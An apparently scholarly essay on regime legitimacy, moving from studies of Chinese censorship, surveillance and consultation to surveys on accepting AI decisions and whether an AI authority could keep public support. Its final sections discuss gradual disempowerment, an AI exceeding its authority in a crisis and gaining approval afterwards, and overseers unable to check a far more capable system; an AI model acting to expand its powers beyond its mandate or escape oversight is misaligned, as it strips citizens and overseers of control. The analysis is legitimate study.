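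The hint was so mild that most people who commented on the design beforehand expected it to make no difference. Yet it made officials more likely to reply publicly, and Chen and colleagues suspect that officials wanted to reassure other dissatisfied people before they organised. It was also the most effective message in both fast-growing and slow-growing counties. Chinese local officials therefore seem to fear protest whether or not results are good.

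Party membership, the main form of co-optation, brought no measurable advantage in this study. Members probably need personal contacts to benefit from membership. The study covers one uncontroversial welfare question and measures replies, so it does not show whether anyone would have received the money.

Distelhorst and Hou (2017) argue in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* that officials have a motive for helping citizens beyond preventing protest. Between July 2012 and August 2013, the researchers sent 1,225 letters to the "mayor's mailboxes" of China's prefecture-level governments. The invented writers included unemployed people, migrant workers, a recent graduate and an entrepreneur, and they asked about poverty relief, the minimum wage, business taxes or how to start a firm. Although the letters concerned individual problems and posed almost no risk of protest, 43 per cent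 received a helpful answer.

American state legislators helped with 42 to 57 per cent of comparable requests in earlier studies, and Italian local bureaucrats with 33 per cent. The comparison slightly favours China, because a prefecture has a large bureaucracy and an American legislator has a small staff. Still, Chinese officials, who face no voters, answered routine questions about as reliably as many officials who do.

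Distelhorst and Hou found that prefectures gave more helpful answers where farming made up a smaller share of the economy and where more strikes were recorded. Local government revenue made no difference once they allowed for other factors. A farming share ten percentage points lower went with a rate of helpful replies three to twelve points higher, depending on the model. Migrant workers got helpful answers to 46 per cent of their letters and graduates to 45 per cent, so the mailboxes do not seem to favour the educated.

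They argue that the government wants the information in the letters, as it does with calls to the complaints hotline. People stop writing if nobody answers, so the government has to provide decent service to keep the information coming, and better service where citizens expect more. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that nervous officials in strike-prone cities answer their mail more carefully. The data on strikes show only a correlation, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

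Elections do not guarantee better service. In *Direct Election, Bureaucratic Appointment and Local Government Responsiveness in Taiwan*, elected local chiefs replied less often than appointed ones, and their replies were shorter and worse. Local elections in Taiwan still depend heavily on personal ties, so chiefs have little reason to help strangers.

### Whether consultation wins support

Answering letters may improve local government without making anyone more loyal. Truex (2017), in *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits*, tested the effect of consultation on loyalty by showing a random selection of Chinese internet users in a survey the online portals that the National People's Congress had opened for public comment. Those who saw the portals were more satisfied with the regime and thought the government more responsive.

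But the effect appeared only among less educated people with little access to politics. Educated people, whom Huntington expected to demand a say as a country grows richer, were no more satisfied. Such consultation may therefore help the party least with the people most likely to cause it trouble. Truex also measured opinions straight after people had seen the portals, and the effect may fade once they have tried to use one.

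Bogs, in *Participation Disenchants*, used survey data and online fieldwork to study Chinese citizens who took part in politics online for the first time. Afterwards, their belief that such participation makes a difference weakened. This was not a randomised experiment, and people may first take part when they have a grievance that would have discouraged them anyway.

Consultation affects policy. An overview of the research in La Vie des idées (2026) cites work by Truex showing that legislative consultation has measurable effects. It also cites Yoel Kornreich, who found that people who follow a particular issue can use online platforms to influence official decisions, but only within narrow limits. Together, these studies suggest that consultation earns the party support mainly by improving what government delivers, and less by persuading people that they share in power.

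### What the censors remove

Censorship could protect a government's reputation by hiding its failures, or protect public order by hiding news of protests. In 2013 King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, tested which it does. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts that their team had written. Some posts were about protests and people linked to them, such as a village's fight over farmland taken for a golf course and a deadly clash in Xinjiang. Others were about topics unconnected to protests, such as an anti-corruption policy, fines for drivers who ran yellow lights and the investigation of a provincial vice-governor. On each topic, some posts supported the government and others criticised it.

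Censors were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to remove posts about the protest-related events than the others. Whether a post praised or criticised the government made no difference, even when it named senior officials. Censors removed posts supporting the police in a clash as readily as posts supporting the protesters.

King and colleagues also set up a private social media site and asked the software company how to keep it within the rules. Sites had a wide choice of censorship tools. In the experiment, two-thirds of the sites held some posts for automatic review. This caught 40 per cent of all posts, and 63 per cent of those never appeared. The keyword filters worked badly and were slightly more likely to hold back praise than criticism, but human censors then corrected many of the mistakes.

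This finding fits poorly with Guriev and Treisman's model, in which rulers censor evidence of their own incompetence. Ordinary users could say online that an official was corrupt or a policy stupid. King and colleagues think the leadership tolerates such complaints because it learns from them which local officials to replace. The censors hid news that other people were already in the streets, which would have given dissatisfied readers reason to think that joining in might be worthwhile.

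The study's results come from new accounts with few readers, and the authorities have long treated famous critics differently. In September 2013, two months after the last round of posts, China's highest court and prosecutors decided that a defamatory false post could be a crime once 5,000 people had viewed it or 500 had shared it. The political scientists Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that earlier research had overstated censors' tolerance, because some of the criticism left online concerned policies on which the government had asked for comments. Control has also tightened since the study. It is good evidence that censors prioritized preventing protest in 2013, but weaker evidence that criticism is safe now.

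In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested how censorship affects what people think. They gave students at two Beijing universities free software for reaching blocked websites, and followed about 1,800 students for 18 months. Free access alone changed very little, because most students did not look for sensitive news. Chen and Yang also encouraged some of them to read foreign news for a few months, and those students kept reading it afterwards. They became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy and less trusting of the government, and these changes lasted.

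Censorship therefore protected the government's reputation for results, at least among these students, even though its main target may have been protest. The block on foreign websites provided only part of that protection. Much of it came from habit, because people who had grown up without foreign news did not miss it. Elite students in Beijing are an unusual group, and Chen and Yang found that they passed on only a little of what they learned to their classmates.

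### Persuading people that the results are good

Advertising a government's results can change how people judge it. Daniel Mattingly and colleagues tested this in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the "China Model" Is Superior* (2024). They showed people in 19 countries on six continents videos from China's external media, from the American government's, from both or from neither. People who watched the Chinese videos became more likely to believe that the Communist Party delivers growth, stability and competent leaders. The share who preferred China's political system to America's rose from about one in six to about half.

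China's economy was the same for everyone in the experiment, so the presentation caused all of this change. A government can therefore build some performance legitimacy through messages alone, at least for a time. Such legitimacy fails the visibility test.

The effect would probably be smaller in China. Most of the viewers had never lived there, and they answered soon after watching. A family in Zhengzhou whose flat has lost a third of its value can check a video against its own experience. But to judge the state of the whole country, the family depends on the media almost as much as a viewer in Argentina does.

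### Police or public services

Governments can respond to discontent by spending on services or by arresting people, and a ruler who gets better at one may do less of the other. The political scientist Xu Xu studied this choice in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). A dictator who does not know which citizens are hostile has to keep everyone fairly content, for example by funding schools and clinics open to all. Surveillance identifies the hostile few, so the police can deal with them directly and the ruler has less need to keep everyone else content.

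Xu tested the idea on the Golden Shield Project, a police information system that reached different Chinese counties at different times. Xu could therefore compare how each county changed after its system arrived with how counties still waiting changed over the same years. Counties with the system spent more on public security and arrested more political activists but provided fewer public goods. If Xu is right, a government that improves its surveillance has less reason to deliver good results.

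The officials who chose the order of the roll-out may have started with counties where they expected trouble, which would weaken the comparison. Xu's results also seem to conflict with the export study, where police and welfare budgets rose together. Both can be right, because a slump increases discontent and leads local leaders to spend more on anything that might contain it, while new surveillance technology makes repression cheaper and leads them to shift towards it. Public goods for everybody also differ from benefits for laid-off workers, which officials can aim at the people most likely to protest.

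In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues tracked purchases of facial-recognition systems by Chinese local governments. Local unrest led the police to buy more of them. To check that the unrest caused the purchases, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but has no other obvious influence on police budgets. They also found that weather that usually brought people out led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology.

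The study finds that officials buy surveillance when they are worried and that the surveillance reduces recorded protests. But people may protest less because they are afraid, while their opinion of the government stays the same or gets worse.

Fear of repression is probably common. In a survey in China described by USC Dornsife, 8 per cent of people said yes when asked directly whether fear of repression was a reason for not protesting. When the researchers used the list method, as Robinson and Tannenberg had, that estimate rose to about 40 per cent, and estimated support for the party fell from above 90 per cent to between 50 and 70 per cent. These figures are consistent with both genuine approval and a great deal of intimidation.

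### Paying for a say

Consultation in China and elections in Singapore might win acceptance because people like having a say, or because they expect it to get them better results. Field studies rarely separate these two reasons, but Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2023) did so in a laboratory in *Outcomes or participation?*. They call acceptance based on what a government achieves "output legitimacy" and acceptance based on how it decides "input legitimacy", which are roughly performance and procedural legitimacy.

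The experiment had five steps:

1. Participants, who were students, earned money by doing a tedious task.
2. The rules asked them to pay part of it as a tax. Nobody checked, and there was no penalty for paying nothing.
3. The tax would go to one or more of ten organisations. Participants marked the ones they found acceptable and guessed which would be most popular. The list included some that students were unlikely to support.
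4. By default, a random draw decided which organisation received the money. Participants could pay to move to a system in which their approvals counted.
5. They stated how much tax they would pay under the default and under each alternative.

The first of three alternatives gave everything to the most popular organisation. The second gave the top three a half, a third and a sixth. The third gave every organisation a share in proportion to its approvals.

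Participants paid substantially more tax when they had a say. They also paid more under the two systems that divided the money than under winner-take-all. They were willing to give up earnings to avoid the random draw, and were most willing to do so for the proportional system. So far, these results seem to strongly support the value of participation.

But almost all of their willingness to pay for a say depended on what they expected it to achieve. People paid to leave the random draw if they liked the organisations they expected to win, and most correctly expected their own favourites to be popular. For them a vote was a way of keeping the money from organisations they disliked. Results also mattered directly, since participants paid more tax when they approved of more of the organisations.

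After Engel and colleagues allowed for the match between what participants wanted and what they expected to win, having a say still raised the tax they paid, but by less. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper from the Max Planck Institute in Bonn, stresses the role of that match and describes participation as a technology for getting the outcomes people want. If participation were only that, a ruler who always knew what people wanted could do without it. The remaining effect suggests that such a ruler would still lose some willing cooperation.

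That ruler would also face the harder problem of deciding whose idea of "good" to use when promising good results. The students in the laboratory wanted a vote on exactly this kind of decision. Measuring competence could not have shown which of ten charities was best, because the students disagreed about what was worth paying for, and much of government involves the same kind of disagreement.

Students who share most of their tastes and give up small sums are an easy case. Their favourites usually won, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who keep losing votes on things that matter to them. Two larger studies partly address this. One, *Voice and Punishment*, a World Bank survey experiment in 50 countries, found that people said they were more willing to pay tax after they had been able to tell the government how to spend the money. The result held on every continent, but the survey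 did not measure whether people actually paid more.

*Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states*, a 2025 working paper, also measured tax payment. It tested participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend part of a public budget. Taking part made people see the government as more legitimate, and this effect lasted, but overall it did not make them pay more tax. Supporters of the governing party became more willing to comply, while supporters of other parties became less willing.

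In the budgeting study, greater legitimacy did not bring greater obedience. The study also shows how giving people a say can backfire when a ruling party organises the participation, because the party's opponents may see the exercise as belonging to the party. Singapore's elections may avoid some of this because opposition parties compete in them and win seats.

### Why a regime without supports might still survive

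The export study gives the clearest evidence that rulers use their other supports more when results weaken. It compares places that differed mainly in what they happened to export, and finds that those that lost more spent more on security and social programmes. The facial-recognition study finds the same reaction to unrest. Neither study shows that the government would have fallen if it had done nothing.

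One reason is that the people making the decisions were protecting themselves. A party secretary who fails to contain a wave of strikes may lose a promotion, even though the Communist Party can easily survive the strikes, most of which are about wages and none of which threatens to replace it. Security spending may therefore be essential to a local official's career but unnecessary for the regime. A ruler may likewise keep a secret police that is probably not needed.

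Another reason is that the data cover a narrow range. Every prefecture in these studies had police, censors, party branches and an army behind it, and the studies compare slightly more of one support with slightly less. We can learn very little from a 2 per cent rise in a security budget about what would happen if the budget fell to zero. The data would fit either a gradual rise in protest as the police withdrew, or protest that stayed low until people realised it had become safe and then rose all at once.

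Repression can also create some of the opposition it is used to control, as Gerschewski argues, so a regime that had never used it might face fewer opponents. Comparisons of local spending cannot test this, because no Chinese county has been free of coercion long enough to show how people there would behave without it.

Chen and Yang came closest to removing one of these supports, censorship, by giving some students uncensored internet access and a reason to use it. Those students thought worse of the government for at least a year, which is evidence that censorship was maintaining some of its approval. But they were a few hundred people, everyone else in the country still read censored news, and each student could reasonably assume that most others still approved of the party. If censorship ended for everyone, people would learn about the government's failures and how many others were unhappy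 about them, but the government would also have a stronger reason to correct those failures. No experiment on individuals can show which effect would be larger.

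## Studies of whether people accept decisions by AI for their results

People accept politicians' decisions for many reasons at once, including party loyalty, habit and the fact that the politicians were elected. Researchers can remove some of these reasons by telling people that a computer made the decision. If people accept it just as readily, they probably care most about results.

### The same budget from three decision-makers

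In April 2019 the social scientists Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 members of a German online panel to read a short text about how the European Union divides its annual budget. Some read that EU politicians decide, as they really do. Others read that an AI system would decide, using all available data to get the best results. The rest read that the system would make proposals and politicians would pass them. Everyone saw the same pie chart of the budget.

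Participants then gave ratings from one to five. The table shows how far these ratings differed from those of participants who read about politicians deciding alone.

| What participants rated | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens had a say | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| The procedure was fair and appropriate | −0.35 | No clear difference |
| The decision would reach its goals | −0.22 | No clear difference |
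| They accepted and agreed with the decision | −0.35 | No clear difference |

Starke and Lünich expected people to dislike how the AI system made decisions but to trust it more than politicians to achieve goals such as better transport links and a cleaner environment. Instead, AI deciding alone had the lowest ratings on everything. Participants agreed less with an identical budget when they thought a machine had drawn it up, so their opinion of the decision-maker seems to have affected their opinion of the result. A ruler who relies on results therefore cannot assume that people will judge the results separately from the ruler.

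The panelists were volunteers and did not represent the German population. The AI system was also imaginary and had no record of good budgets, which gave participants little reason to trust it. Politicians also scored low, at 1.9 out of five, for giving citizens a say.

Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, used a similar design for a more practical problem, choosing sites for wind turbines. They asked 1,205 Germans to judge a process in which politicians decided alone or with help from AI. Participants thought citizens had slightly less say when AI was involved, but their ratings of the procedure and the results did not detectably differ. Describing energy supply as a security threat after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine did not make AI more acceptable. Both experiments suggest that people mind AI advice very little as long as politicians make the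 decision.

### How much accuracy is worth

When asked directly, most people say they want algorithms to be both accurate and transparent. In a conjoint experiment, they have to choose among options that differ in several features at once, and researchers work out from many such choices how much each feature matters.

*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* reports two conjoint experiments with more than 3,000 Germans, in samples representative of adults up to the age of 74. One algorithm predicted burglaries for the police and the other predicted people's risk of skin cancer. Participants chose ten times between versions of an algorithm that differed in how open they were to inspection, whether the people affected had helped to design them, and how effective they were, meaning the share of real cases they caught.

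Participants gave up transparency and involvement in the design for small gains in effectiveness, which is the strongest evidence in these studies that people accept AI for its results. But they chose between algorithms, so the experiments do not show whether they would have preferred a human. The experiments also involved goals that nearly everyone shares, such as finding tumours and preventing burglaries, whereas the students in the laboratory tax study disagreed about what was worth paying for.

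Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment in Britain on systems that combined AI with human officials to process visas and parking permits. People were more willing to accept systems that were accurate and cheap, explained how they worked, allowed appeals, kept data from being shared and did not involve private companies. They also tended to prefer more human involvement, but they preferred less when officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, perhaps because they expected officials to be inconsistent.

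Horvath and colleagues thought people might forgive an inaccurate or expensive system if more humans were involved, but found little evidence of this. Participants cared about results, but also about appeals and transparency, which are part of the procedure.

Even proof of better results may not persuade people to do without humans. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March 2026 to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3 per cent would rely on the AI alone, 14 per cent would rely on a human alone, and 81 per cent wanted both. Those who wanted both may not have valued human judgment for its own sake, since a human might catch mistakes that the AI missed.

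### Who would let AI replace politicians

König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, asked 1,115 Germans about uses of AI with increasing amounts of power, from routine paperwork to making decisions in place of politicians and standing for election. Average support fell as the AI's power increased, and only routine paperwork scored above the midpoint of the scale. Support for replacing politicians was very low, although about one respondent in ten rated it at or above the midpoint.

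König also asked people what kind of democracy they wanted. This made almost no difference to their views on AI in offices or as an adviser, which depended mainly on how optimistic they were about AI in general. It did affect whether they would accept AI replacing politicians. People were less willing to accept this if they valued open disagreement and the chance to contest decisions, or if they thought politics should carry out the single true will of the people. Support was higher among those who wanted politicians simply to satisfy public demand or were happy to leave politics to professionals.

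Surprisingly, people who wanted experts to govern were no keener on AI than anyone else. König suggests that they had human experts in mind. Dissatisfaction with politics was barely related to support for AI, so citizens who lose faith in their politicians will not necessarily want a machine instead. The survey can show only whether these opinions are correlated, not whether one causes another.

*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) surveyed 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan. In both countries, people were more willing to let AI help members of parliament than to let it replace them in making decisions, and the British were especially opposed to replacement. Younger people and men were generally more supportive. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026), by the same researchers, found that people in both countries were fairly open to AI handling routine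 administration but less so when decisions were complex or required discretion.

In both studies by Pickering and colleagues, people who trusted their government were more willing to accept its use of AI. They may assume that a competent and honest government will choose a good system and correct its mistakes. If so, some of what seems to be acceptance of AI comes from trust in the government using it.

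The 2026 article also cites research by Haesevoets and colleagues, who found that people trust AI almost as much as human experts to produce efficient, effective results. But people rate AI poorly on whether citizens have a say and whether the process is open and fair. Many people therefore seem to think AI is competent to make decisions without believing that it should make them.

### Whether good experiences change people's minds

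If people judge AI by its results, those who have done well out of its decisions should become more willing to let it make others. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by the political scientists Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv that tested this on more than 1,500 American workers. They did the fieldwork in early 2023, through an online marketplace for small paid tasks:

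1. Workers said how far they supported using algorithms instead of officials for decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and who should receive food stamps.
2. A few days later, they learned whether they had got the better-paid of two tasks, worth three dollars instead of one. Some were told that an algorithm had decided and others that a member of staff had.
3. The task was to rate expert comments. Depending on the group, these were mostly favourable to AI, mostly critical of it, or about fashion.
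4. Four to seven days after the task, a seemingly unconnected employer asked for their views on algorithms in government again.

Having an algorithm as a boss did not change workers' views on AI in government, whether it gave them the better task or refused it. They had noticed the algorithm, since those it managed were less satisfied and put in less effort. But workers who read favourable comments became somewhat more supportive, and those who read critical ones became less so, even when the comments contradicted their earlier beliefs.

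The people whom the AI served well did not become more willing to be governed by AI, which is a problem for the idea that an AI system could win authority simply by serving people well. But the benefit was only two dollars, and people might respond differently to an algorithm that had treated them well for years. People also seem to form their views of government AI partly from what others tell them about it, so whoever controls that information could influence how good the AI's results appear.

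People's support for government use of AI may depend as much on what they learn about it as on how much they learn. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that people who hear about AI's benefits will still turn against its use in tax, welfare or bail decisions once they consider that its decisions are hard to assess or contest and that government could become dependent on it.

### What people tell pollsters and how they vote

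Polls that ask about AI running a country get very different answers. The best-known figures come from IE University in Spain. In its 2019 survey, a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) describes the university's 2021 survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries, about 250 in each. About half of the Europeans favoured giving parliamentary seats to AI, but 69 per cent of the British opposed it.

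König points out that the 2021 question combined two proposals, cutting the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to an AI. Some people may have said yes because they wanted a smaller parliament. When König asked Germans only whether AI should decide in place of politicians, few agreed.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. According to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), 60 per cent opposed giving AI any role in decisions about how to govern the country, although 74 per cent supported its use in helping to forecast the weather and 70 per cent in helping to detect financial crime.

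Later that year, Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power* found that 41 per cent of likely voters under 40 would support taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system make most policy decisions, while 49 per cent were opposed. The firm ran the survey with the Heartland Institute, an advocacy group. Part of the gap between the two polls reflects age, since younger people are generally more open to AI, but the questions were also worded differently.

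Unlike an answer to a pollster, a vote has consequences. Activists have put forward AI "politicians", including SAM in New Zealand, Alisa in Russia and Leader Lars in Denmark. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) notes that they attracted more media attention than votes. An "AI Mayor" in Japan drew thousands of votes in a Tokyo district in 2018 but only 516 in 2022. Voters may have rejected these candidates as novelties with no chance of winning, so the results are weak evidence of how a serious AI candidate with a good record would do.

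### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania became the first country to give an AI system a government post by appointing a chatbot named Diella as minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Prime Minister Edi Rama defended the appointment by its expected results. According to 98.3 FM The Word's *Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds*, he said Diella would help reduce the country's extensive corruption.

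Diella is still not a case of rule by results alone. Its first address to parliament included the line "I am not here to replace people but to assist them". The government that appointed it also has to face elections, so Albanians who are unhappy with how the state awards contracts can vote against Rama. Those who approve of Diella may be approving of Rama's campaign against corruption.

Mistakes made by much simpler systems have caused political trouble for governments elsewhere. In the Netherlands, a biased algorithm for detecting benefit fraud led to false accusations against thousands of families, and the public outcry led the government to resign in 2021. Britain's education department dropped an algorithm for predicting exam grades in 2020 after widespread criticism. In both countries the public could hold politicians responsible for the algorithm's mistakes.

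### Judging one decision and accepting a ruler

Participants in these experiments also judged AI working under an elected government. They rated one budget, one set of wind farms or one kind of permit, knowing that politicians could switch the system off and that voters could remove the politicians. Accepting a parking decision under those conditions is very different from accepting an AI system that nobody can remove. Even in polls about handing most policy decisions to AI, respondents had to imagine for themselves what would happen to the courts, the constitution and future elections.

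The studies also measured opinions at one moment or over a few days. To learn whether good results can turn into lasting loyalty, researchers would have to follow people through years of good decisions by an AI system and then through a run of bad ones. They would also need to see whether people obeyed the system.

These gaps could mean that the findings overstate or understate people's acceptance of decisions by AI. People may accept AI in the studies only because they trust the humans in charge of it. But much of the opposition dates from when few people had used a capable AI system. Only 15 per cent of the workers Margalit and Raviv studied were familiar with ChatGPT when the experiment began.

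Most participants also lived in Germany, Britain, Japan or the United States, where people are used to choosing their rulers. The 2021 IE University survey included China, but its question about parliamentary seats means much less there. If König is right that attachment to liberal democracy makes people less willing to let AI replace politicians, an AI authority might meet less resistance where that attachment is weaker.

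## What an AI authority would lack, and how far the comparison holds

Nobody has yet lived under an AI ruler, so the record of human governments has to supply some of the evidence. An AI authority is an AI system whose decisions bind people, whether it holds the power itself or exercises it under a human institution. Applied to such a system, the record suggests this argument:

1. No known government has stayed in power on results alone.
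2. An AI authority would have nothing but results to justify its power.
3. People who accept a ruler only for its results stop doing so when the results are bad.
4. An AI authority would therefore lose public acceptance at its first serious failure.

The argument is only about whether people would accept rule by an AI system. A record good enough to win them over would not by itself give the system the right to rule.

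No known government has ruled on results alone, though perhaps more out of caution than necessity. A dictator who might face prison after losing power has good reason to keep the secret police, even when the economy is doing well. An AI system that accepted shutdown would have no such reason, so it could in principle govern without the safeguards against losing power that human rulers always keep. Its owners and operators might still want those safeguards, since they would have money and careers to protect.

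A run of good years can outweigh a bad one, so a ruler with a long record need not lose acceptance at the first serious failure. But people might be less patient with an AI than with a human government. In Guriev and Treisman's model, citizens tolerate a ruler who seems somewhat worse than the likely replacement because a revolt would itself do them harm. An elected government could swap one AI system for another with much less harm, so citizens would have less reason to wait for a better year. That would protect people from a bad system but make any particular system's authority fragile.

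### What an AI would have in place of each support

A mandate depends on people recognising the procedure that gave a ruler power. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the history of social media to argue that good performance cannot replace this recognition. Social media companies let far more people publish and organise than before, yet the public still asked why a few firms should set the rules for speech. Meta, which owns Facebook, responded by creating an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions to remove posts and gives reasons for its rulings. Abiri thinks such a board can make the decisions seem less arbitrary but cannot justify the company's power to make them. An AI developer that writes a rulebook for its own model faces the same problem.

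An AI system could still offer some procedural legitimacy without an election. Abiri cites a 2021 study in China in which people thought a policy more legitimate if the government followed legal forms, even when the policy was online censorship and the law gave them no rights against the state. Letting people speak and treating them with respect had a larger effect. A system that applied published rules equally to everyone might do well on legal form. It would do worse on giving reasons if nobody could understand how it reached its decisions, though Abiri suggests partial remedies, such as plain-language letters about serious decisions and impartial review.

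Abiri also proposes that legislatures or public agencies adopt the rules for powerful AI systems after consulting representative groups of citizens. This would supply a real mandate, but it would come from the legislature and not from the systems' results.

A founding story is harder to supply for an AI authority. The Chinese Communist Party can point to 1949, and Singapore's ruling party to independence and the poverty that came before growth. Huntington noted that the revolutions in countries such as China, Vietnam and Cuba were nationalist as well as communist, which gave those regimes a strength that the regimes in Soviet-occupied Eastern Europe lacked. Most countries would have to get an advanced AI system from an American or Chinese company, so it would look more like a government that came from abroad. In the few countries that build such systems, leaders could present one as a national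 achievement, as China's leaders already do with robots, but people would probably be prouder of the nation or its leaders than of the system.

The companies that built and ran an AI authority would have a stake in it because they would earn money from it, and officials might welcome a system that made their departments look good. But its main attraction is that it could do the work of ministers, judges and officials, and each job it took over would leave one fewer person who owed a position to the government. The People's Action Party makes ambitious people ministers. If an AI authority did those jobs, the same people would be outside the government, with time to organise against it.

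An AI authority would also have to rely on the state's police for enforcement. Officers obey an elected government out of duty, habit and professional loyalty, and because it pays them. They might transfer some of this loyalty to the AI while the state told them to, but they would be least certain to obey when the AI had just failed badly and needed them to control the resulting crowds. In October 1989 the police in Leipzig let the marchers pass, although they had served the East German state for years.

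### An AI that rarely fails

A defender of AI authority could answer that only rulers who fail need a reserve of loyalty, and that a sufficiently capable AI might almost never fail. People already board aircraft that computers fly for most of the journey, and they feel no loyalty to the computers.

But a government can fail in many more ways than an aircraft. The table shows the chance of at least one serious failure in thirty years, using hypothetical failure rates and assuming that failures in different policy areas are independent.

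| Chance of a serious failure each year, in each area | AI governs one area | AI governs ten areas |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% |

An AI that governed ten areas would have to fail less often than once in a thousand years in each of them to have a good chance of getting through a generation without a failure. A failure in one area might not discredit it in the others. But no government can control some causes of bad years, such as a pandemic or a slump in world trade, and people may blame the ruler for those too.

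Citizens who had grown up with reliable AI government might also stop being satisfied with one that rarely failed, because they would judge it by a higher standard. Each upgrade would raise the question of whether the new version deserved credit for the old version's record. Human successors raise the same question, but they arrive much less often than new AI models do.

People also disagree about what counts as success. Suppose an AI closes small hospitals and moves their staff to cities, cutting the average wait for treatment by a quarter. Someone who lives two hours from the nearest remaining hospital could accept every forecast the AI made and still think the policy a failure. Better forecasts would not settle the dispute, which is about how to weigh long journeys for some people against shorter waits for others. If the same towns lost out repeatedly, a good national average would give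 their residents little reason to accept the next decision. In Singapore in 2011, complaints about the costs of fast growth contributed to the ruling party's worst election result.

Even people who agree on the goal may be unable to tell whether an AI has achieved it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a system whose abilities far exceed those of any human institution. Rost starts from the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that people have reason to obey an authority if doing so helps them act on reasons they already have. They do not need to follow the authority's thinking, but must be able to judge its track record. Rost regards this as the most promising basis for AI authority, and thinks it could work while the gap in ability is moderate.

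When the gap is very large, Rost sees three difficulties:

- **Comparison.** To judge an economic policy, people have to estimate what would have happened without it. An AI that influences the whole economy changes the conditions they would use for the comparison.
- **Measurement.** A system that can predict how people will measure its success can also influence those measurements.
- **Regress.** Someone has to decide whether the measurements capture what people care about, and the AI may be the only one able to tell. Citizens would then be relying on its judgment to check its judgment.

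These difficulties matter less for results that people experience directly. A resident knows whether a benefit arrived or a street feels safe, whatever the system reports. The difficulties matter most for decisions with slow or widely spread effects, such as research, pensions or climate policy. Rost suggests giving AI authority only over areas where people can assess outcomes, and having several systems check one another. A second system from another developer would help only if it made different mistakes, which is uncertain when developers train their models on similar data.

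### Borrowing a mandate from an elected government

An AI system that works for an elected government may not need a mandate of its own. Central banks are the usual comparison. A legislature creates the bank and gives it a narrow task, such as keeping inflation near 2 per cent, and the bank sets interest rates without asking voters. Voters do not choose the bank's governor directly, but they elect the politicians who do and who can change the law.

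Central banks have also survived a serious failure. In 2022 inflation passed 9 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in Britain, yet the central banks of both countries went on setting interest rates. Their legal mandate kept them working after they had lost some of the admiration their results had earned. Makhlouf (2026), speaking as governor of Ireland's central bank, said that central banks had faced closer scrutiny since the inflation and that some parts of the world were again debating their independence. IESE Insight, a business school publication, reports that people once thought central banks nearly infallible but now see them as agencies that must answer for the power delegated to them.

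If an AI authority had a mandate from an elected government, the argument from human governments would not apply to it, because it would not rest on results alone. The elected government would take the blame for bad decisions, as the Dutch government did when it resigned over false accusations of benefit fraud, and angry citizens could vote it out. An AI authority under China's leadership would rely instead on the party's account of history and its police.

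Delegated authority lasts only as long as the body that granted it defends it. Brookings reports that American presidents have often pressed the Federal Reserve for lower interest rates, and that Congress has done little about recent threats to the Fed's independence. An AI system with a similar mandate could lose it to a president who disliked its decisions, however good its results. This would help if the system was making mistakes, but it would also make the system's authority depend on current politics.

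The borrower's powers can also outgrow the mandate. George Bridges, a Conservative peer, wrote in *The Spectator* that a House of Lords committee found a "democratic deficit" at the Bank of England, because its powers had grown while Parliament's means of holding it to account had not. Rost describes three ways a capable AI system's powers could grow like this. Legislators who saw it do well in one area might hand it another. In a crisis, it might exceed its authority and receive approval afterwards because the action worked. And since most policy areas overlap, a system responsible for energy could find reasons to intervene in housing or transport. Each extension might have majority support, yet together they could leave elected politicians with little to decide.

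Elected politicians also have to be able to judge the system. A central bank publishes the minutes of its meetings, its leaders answer questions from legislators, and politicians choose its next leaders. Rost points out that these checks are largely independent, so if a bank's minutes reveal little, its leaders still have to answer legislators' questions. But all three checks depend on overseers who can assess the bank's work. If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, they could not follow its records, evaluate its answers or know when to replace it, so the three checks would fail together.

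Rost's conclusion applies to a system that is far ahead of humans in nearly every field. An AI that set parking charges or allocated school places would be easier to supervise than a central bank. Rost also accepts that the case against the more capable system would weaken if its reasoning were merely hard to inspect, because researchers might develop tools for reading it. The problem would remain if humans could not follow the reasoning even with full access to it.

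*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how a mandate could become empty without anyone withdrawing it. Elections would continue and politicians would still sign the laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. Voters could change the government at each election, but the next one would take the same advice. The AI would keep its borrowed mandate, and voters could no longer use elections to correct it.

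### Persuading people to stay loyal

Whoever ran an AI authority could also use AI to produce the supports it lacked. In 1991, before computers could argue with each citizen individually, Huntington thought an "electronic dictatorship" was possible but not highly probable. Such a government would justify itself by manipulating information.

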